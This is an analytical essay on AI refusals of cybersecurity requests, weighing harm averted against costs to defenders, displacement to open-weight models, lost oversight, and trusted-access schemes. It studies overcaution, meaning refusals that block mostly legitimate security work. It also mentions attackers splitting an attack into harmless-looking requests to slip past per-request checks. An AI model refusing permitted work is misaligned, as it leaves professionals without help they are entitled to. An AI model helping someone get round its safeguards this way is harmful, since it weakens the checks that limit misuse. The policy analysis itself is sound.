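The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* attributes displacement, in which blocked offenders switch to another target or method, to the offender's motivation, familiarity with other methods, and nearby opportunities. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has improved its security. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to keep looking, but even they commit less crime in the short term because learning a new method takes time.

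A curious teenager asking a chatbot for malware may resemble the shoplifter, while a ransomware gang resembles the career criminal. The same three factors predict how professionals behave. An incident responder is highly motivated, often knows other models, and can reach them easily. If motivation drives switching, responders should switch more often than casual attackers but not necessarily more often than organised criminals.

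The analogy with crime fails in several ways. Offenders tend to stay close to places they know, and distance makes them less likely to move. But another AI model is only a few clicks away, and most of what a user has learned about writing requests still works there. One skilled person can also publish an uncensored model for thousands of others to use, while a burglar who learns to pick a new lock doesn't give other burglars that ability.

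Displacement to an open-weight model is also harder to detect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing acknowledges that studies may miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. An attacker refused by an AI service can run a model on their own computer, which is also hard to detect and may be among the most attractive options. Low recorded displacement after AI refusals would therefore be less reassuring than it is after a tram stop is redesigned.

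Finally, a refusal has to prevent more harm than a shop's cameras do to be worthwhile, because it obstructs more legitimate users. Cameras rarely stop customers from shopping, so they can be worthwhile even if they prevent only a few thefts. Refusing requests for malware analysis turns away mostly legitimate users, at least in the example where 99 per cent of requests are legitimate.

The evidence from criminology is therefore good reason not to assume that every refused attacker will switch models. It doesn't show how many will, and most of the differences between the two cases suggest that attackers switch between AI models more easily than thieves move between neighbourhoods.

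### The burden on defenders

Lukasz Olejnik, the technology consultant, told Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers still have capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage" (AsiaOne). In the formula, this means that attackers have a higher substitution rate or better substitutes than defenders. That is plausible where defenders must follow purchasing rules, protect clients' data and answer to regulators. Because the disadvantage comes from the difference between the two groups, a developer could reduce it by refusing less or by making help easier for defenders to get.

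Ng's argument is about the size of B. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, he writes that AI agents now help attackers find flaws faster, and that several security officers have told him refusals frustrate them. If he is right, a code review is worth more than it used to be, because an attacker is more likely to find any flaw the developers miss.

Faster attackers can change the result. Suppose a review has a 1 per cent chance of preventing a break-in that would do 500 units of harm, which makes the review worth 5. If faster attackers make that break-in three times as likely, the review is worth 15, and the expected harm from refusing it rises from 3.2 to about 9.2. Refusing then does net harm even if only 40 per cent of attackers can find a substitute. But H may rise too, because the attackers who find flaws faster are using the kind of AI help that a refusal withholds. The result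 depends on whether H or the value of the review grows more.

Better evidence on B would help. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, wants policymakers to test whether American models are useful for defence in practice instead of assuming they are. The benchmarks would be based on the experience of working security specialists.

### When one success could be catastrophic

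The case for refusing is strongest when a single success could kill very large numbers of people. Suppose only one request in 100,000 is malicious, but each malicious request could do 10 million units of harm. With the other numbers from the first example, a refusal averts 28 units of harm and causes a little over 3. Refusing is worthwhile unless substitutes replace about 97 per cent or more of the refused help.

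AI companies increasingly depend on this kind of protection. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how companies have moved from arguing that their models are too weak to help with biological misuse to relying on safeguards against it. It judges that giving extremists the models available at the time of publication would somewhat increase biological risk, and it expects later models to be much more dangerous.

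A large enough H would justify refusing almost anything, so H should count only the harm that the particular answer adds. If an answer to a general biology question raises the chance of a 10-million-unit disaster by one in 10,000, its H is 1,000, not 10 million. With one malicious request in 100,000, refusing the question averts at most 0.01 units of harm and still does about 3 units of harm. The argument therefore supports strict refusals for the few answers that would remove a major obstacle, but not for everything on the same subject. In mid-2025, AI help did not significantly change how many novices completed a set of laboratory tasks, which suggests that few answers then came close to removing a major obstacle for them.

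Substitutes also matter more when one success is enough to cause the harm. Suppose ten people want to cause the same disaster, and each would succeed with the refused answer. If substitutes give each of them a 72 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is about three in a million. The refusals would reduce the number of successes but would almost certainly not prevent all of them. If substitutes give each person only a 5 per cent chance, the chance that all ten fail is 60 per cent.

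Refusals can therefore provide strong protection against a catastrophe only while good alternatives are scarce. That is a reason to keep refusing the most dangerous requests, and for the whole industry to agree to refuse them. Security work is different because most attacks do limited damage and victims can often recover, so preventing a quarter of the attacks prevents about a quarter of the total damage, even if the rest succeed.

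### What happens to oversight?

A developer that refuses a request may also lose the ability to monitor the person who made it. How much anyone else can see depends on where that person goes. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between open models run on a user's own machines, on general cloud services, and on services that specialise in hosting models. The developer sees nothing by default in all three cases, but a specialised host knows which model it is running and could cooperate with the developer on monitoring. Moving to a specialised host therefore reduces oversight less than running the model on one's own machines.

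The formula includes this loss only for legitimate users, as part of C. In the example, C is small, and switching remains better for society than giving up as long as C is less than the 4 units of benefit that the substitute restores. The harm from lost monitoring is probably far below 4 units for a team reading its own logs, but it could be higher than 4 for a team building working attacks, because a thief who broke in could also use the unmonitored model.

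A malicious user's switch has a similar cost, which could be subtracted from the harm averted:

lost oversight of attackers = m × s_m × L

L is the value of being able to watch an attacker who stays. If L is 50 units, the loss is 0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4 units per request, and the harm averted falls from 2.8 to 2.4.

L may be smaller than it seems. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether developers can reliably identify malicious searches for software flaws, because legitimate users make the same searches. The ambiguity that causes false refusals therefore limits monitoring too. But an investigator can find a pattern in weeks of requests, while a refusal has to rest on what the developer knows at that moment.

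Professionals may also object to being watched. In late October 2026, OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue, the part of its trusted access programme for finding and fixing flaws, that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models and strengthen safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that users were angry because they feared training models that would compete with their own businesses. Fouad Matin, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company later clarified that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

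A researcher who doesn't trust that assurance can move to an open-weight model, and OpenAI would then lose the oversight that the data was meant to provide. A developer can monitor only the people who keep using its models, so if it wants more monitoring, it has to make staying worthwhile for them.

### Dependence on foreign models

Many of the best substitutes are Chinese, so refusals by American companies can lead American defenders to depend on Chinese developers. AsiaOne reports that Beijing is promoting open models as an alternative to American ones, and that state media present them as an answer to an American-led "AI Iron Curtain". Zhipu AI, whose model Hugging Face used, had raised about $4 billion in a share sale earlier that month. Refusals explain at most a small part of its success, since its models were also cheap.

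Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors (hidden flaws that someone can exploit later) and that they weaken American competitors. But he argues that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused it.

A ban would also affect professionals and criminals differently. If it reduced the professionals' substitution rate from 50 to 20 per cent, the loss from each refusal would rise from 3.2 to about 4.3 units. Criminals would ignore the ban, so the harm averted would stay at 2.8. A country that wants its companies to avoid foreign models therefore has more reason to reduce false refusals at home first. American open-weight models are another option, though the best of them lags further behind the leading hosted models than the best Chinese one does.

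A Chinese company could stop publishing new models, although American teams could keep using the ones they had already downloaded. This risk grows as more teams switch, so a fixed C for each switch probably understates the harm if switching becomes common.

### How do the alternatives to refusing compare?

Developers have options between refusing everyone and answering everyone. Shrenik Kothari, the bank analyst who opposed simply removing the safeguards, told Reuters that companies should move from a uniform refusal to "controlled capability allocation", which means deciding who gets which capabilities. Trusted access is one way to do this. Developers can also give partial answers or judge requests by their content, and each approach changes different terms of the formula.

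Suppose a partial answer gives professionals who don't switch 40 per cent of the benefit of a full answer, and lets attackers who don't switch do 10 per cent of the harm. The loss to professionals falls from 3.2 to 2.2 units, while the harm averted falls only from 2.8 to 2.6, so the policy is slightly better than answering in full. If attackers also get 40 per cent, the harm averted drops to 2.0 and the advantage disappears. Partial answers work only when the information that helps defenders is different from the information that helps attackers. People prefer partial answers to flat refusals, but that doesn't show that the answers separate the two kinds of information.

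Linder and colleagues suggest that a developer could let a model explain an action or write code for it, but not carry it out. Experts would lose little because they can run the code themselves, while novice attackers and junior defenders would lose more.

Judging requests by their content changes which ones the developer refuses. Linder and colleagues give four versions of a request about a private codebase. In the first, the user asks the model to scan the code for syntax errors, and in the second, for common security flaws. In the third, the user also asks it to write an attack for any flaw it finds. In the fourth, the user also asks it to find vulnerable systems on the internet and run the attack against them. The model would do more of an attacker's work in each version than in the one before, and a developer could refuse only the last two, or only the last.

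Their framework's five ratings correspond roughly to terms in the formula. Three of them help to estimate H: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm could follow, and how much expertise the answer supplies. The defensive benefit is B. How often legitimate users make such a request is weak evidence about m, since a request that defenders almost never make is more likely to come from an attacker.

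Small technical details can change the ratings. Two requests were for ways to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Established lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues' experts rated the Windows request as less harmful, less technically demanding and more common among legitimate users.

This kind of sorting can be very effective if malicious requests are concentrated. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 requests ask for working attacks, and that these include eight of the ten malicious requests, each with an H of 1,200. The other 900 include two malicious requests, each with an H of 200, so the average H of the malicious requests is still 1,000. If the developer refuses only the 100, it averts 2,688 units of harm, compared with 2,800 if it refuses all 1,000. The loss from refusing legitimate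 requests falls from about 3,218 units to 299.

Attackers will try to avoid the refused category, and they can do so by splitting an attack into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues regard this as a serious limitation of judging one request at a time. If half of the eight attackers avoided refusal this way, the harm averted would fall to 1,344 units, still well above the harm caused by refusing. Sorting errors are another problem. The experts rated requests by hand and sometimes disagreed, and a developer would need a program to rate millions of them.

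Trusted access screens users instead of requests. Suppose again that 30 per cent of legitimate users and 1 per cent of malicious ones pass a check. Out of 100,000 requests, the developer now answers 29,700 legitimate ones and ten malicious ones. That restores about 96,500 units of benefit and lets through 2,800 units of harm. Because many legitimate users have passed the check, the malicious share of the group still refused rises from 1 to 1.4 per cent, and refusing that group becomes worthwhile.

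The table compares the four policies per 1,000 requests, using the more favourable version of the partial answer.

| Policy | Terms it changes | Harm averted | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | None | 2,800 | 3,218 | −418 |
| Give partial answers | Shares of B and H that users still get | 2,600 | 2,228 | +373 |
| Refuse by content | m, H and B of the refused requests | 2,688 | 299 | +2,389 |
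| Offer trusted access | m of those still refused | 2,772 | 2,252 | +520 |

Judging by content ranks first because the example assumes that 80 per cent of the malicious requests fall in a tenth of the traffic. If legitimate and malicious requests looked identical, as they often do in malware work, sorting by content would achieve nothing and trusted access would be better. A developer can also combine the two approaches by answering low-risk requests from anyone and high-risk ones only from people it has checked.

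Anthropic already does something like this, but with a strict first stage. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", and that the company is still working to reduce false alarms in secure coding. The value of the whole system therefore depends heavily on how many professionals pass the check.

Anthropic sets stricter requirements for riskier work. The middle of its three tiers covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and applicants need background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic aims to decide these applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the American government.

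Some of the rules guard against stolen accounts, which would let attackers in under a professional's name. Members of the lowest tier must replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026 they must stop using long-lived keys and adopt a login method that resists phishing. These rules keep the formula's m low among approved users, but they add work that a small team may not have time for.

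Trusted access can be worth more to professionals than the answer they were refused. Johnson reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, announced on 5 November 2026 for a limited number of vetted customers, outperforms the company's general GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even those that Astra does not refuse. OpenAI trained it to follow instructions about which systems it may access, and the model checks in with the company more often when a user asks for something risky. A more capable model raises B for approved users, but it also raises H if one of them is malicious or loses control of an account.

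The main weakness of trusted access is that it leaves out some legitimate professionals. Anthropic says it may turn down an organisation whose identity it cannot verify, or one that could be compelled to hand over its access. A legitimate team in a country with an intrusive government could fail the second test. Trusted access does nothing to reduce the refusals such teams face, and they would most likely turn to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

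Restricting access also gives AI companies a new kind of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months in 2026 lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos Preview model. Access now affects which security firms can compete, and the companies that grant it also profit from selling it. A developer that profits from its restricted model has less reason to reduce false refusals in its general model, because each false refusal gives a professional another reason to apply for restricted access.
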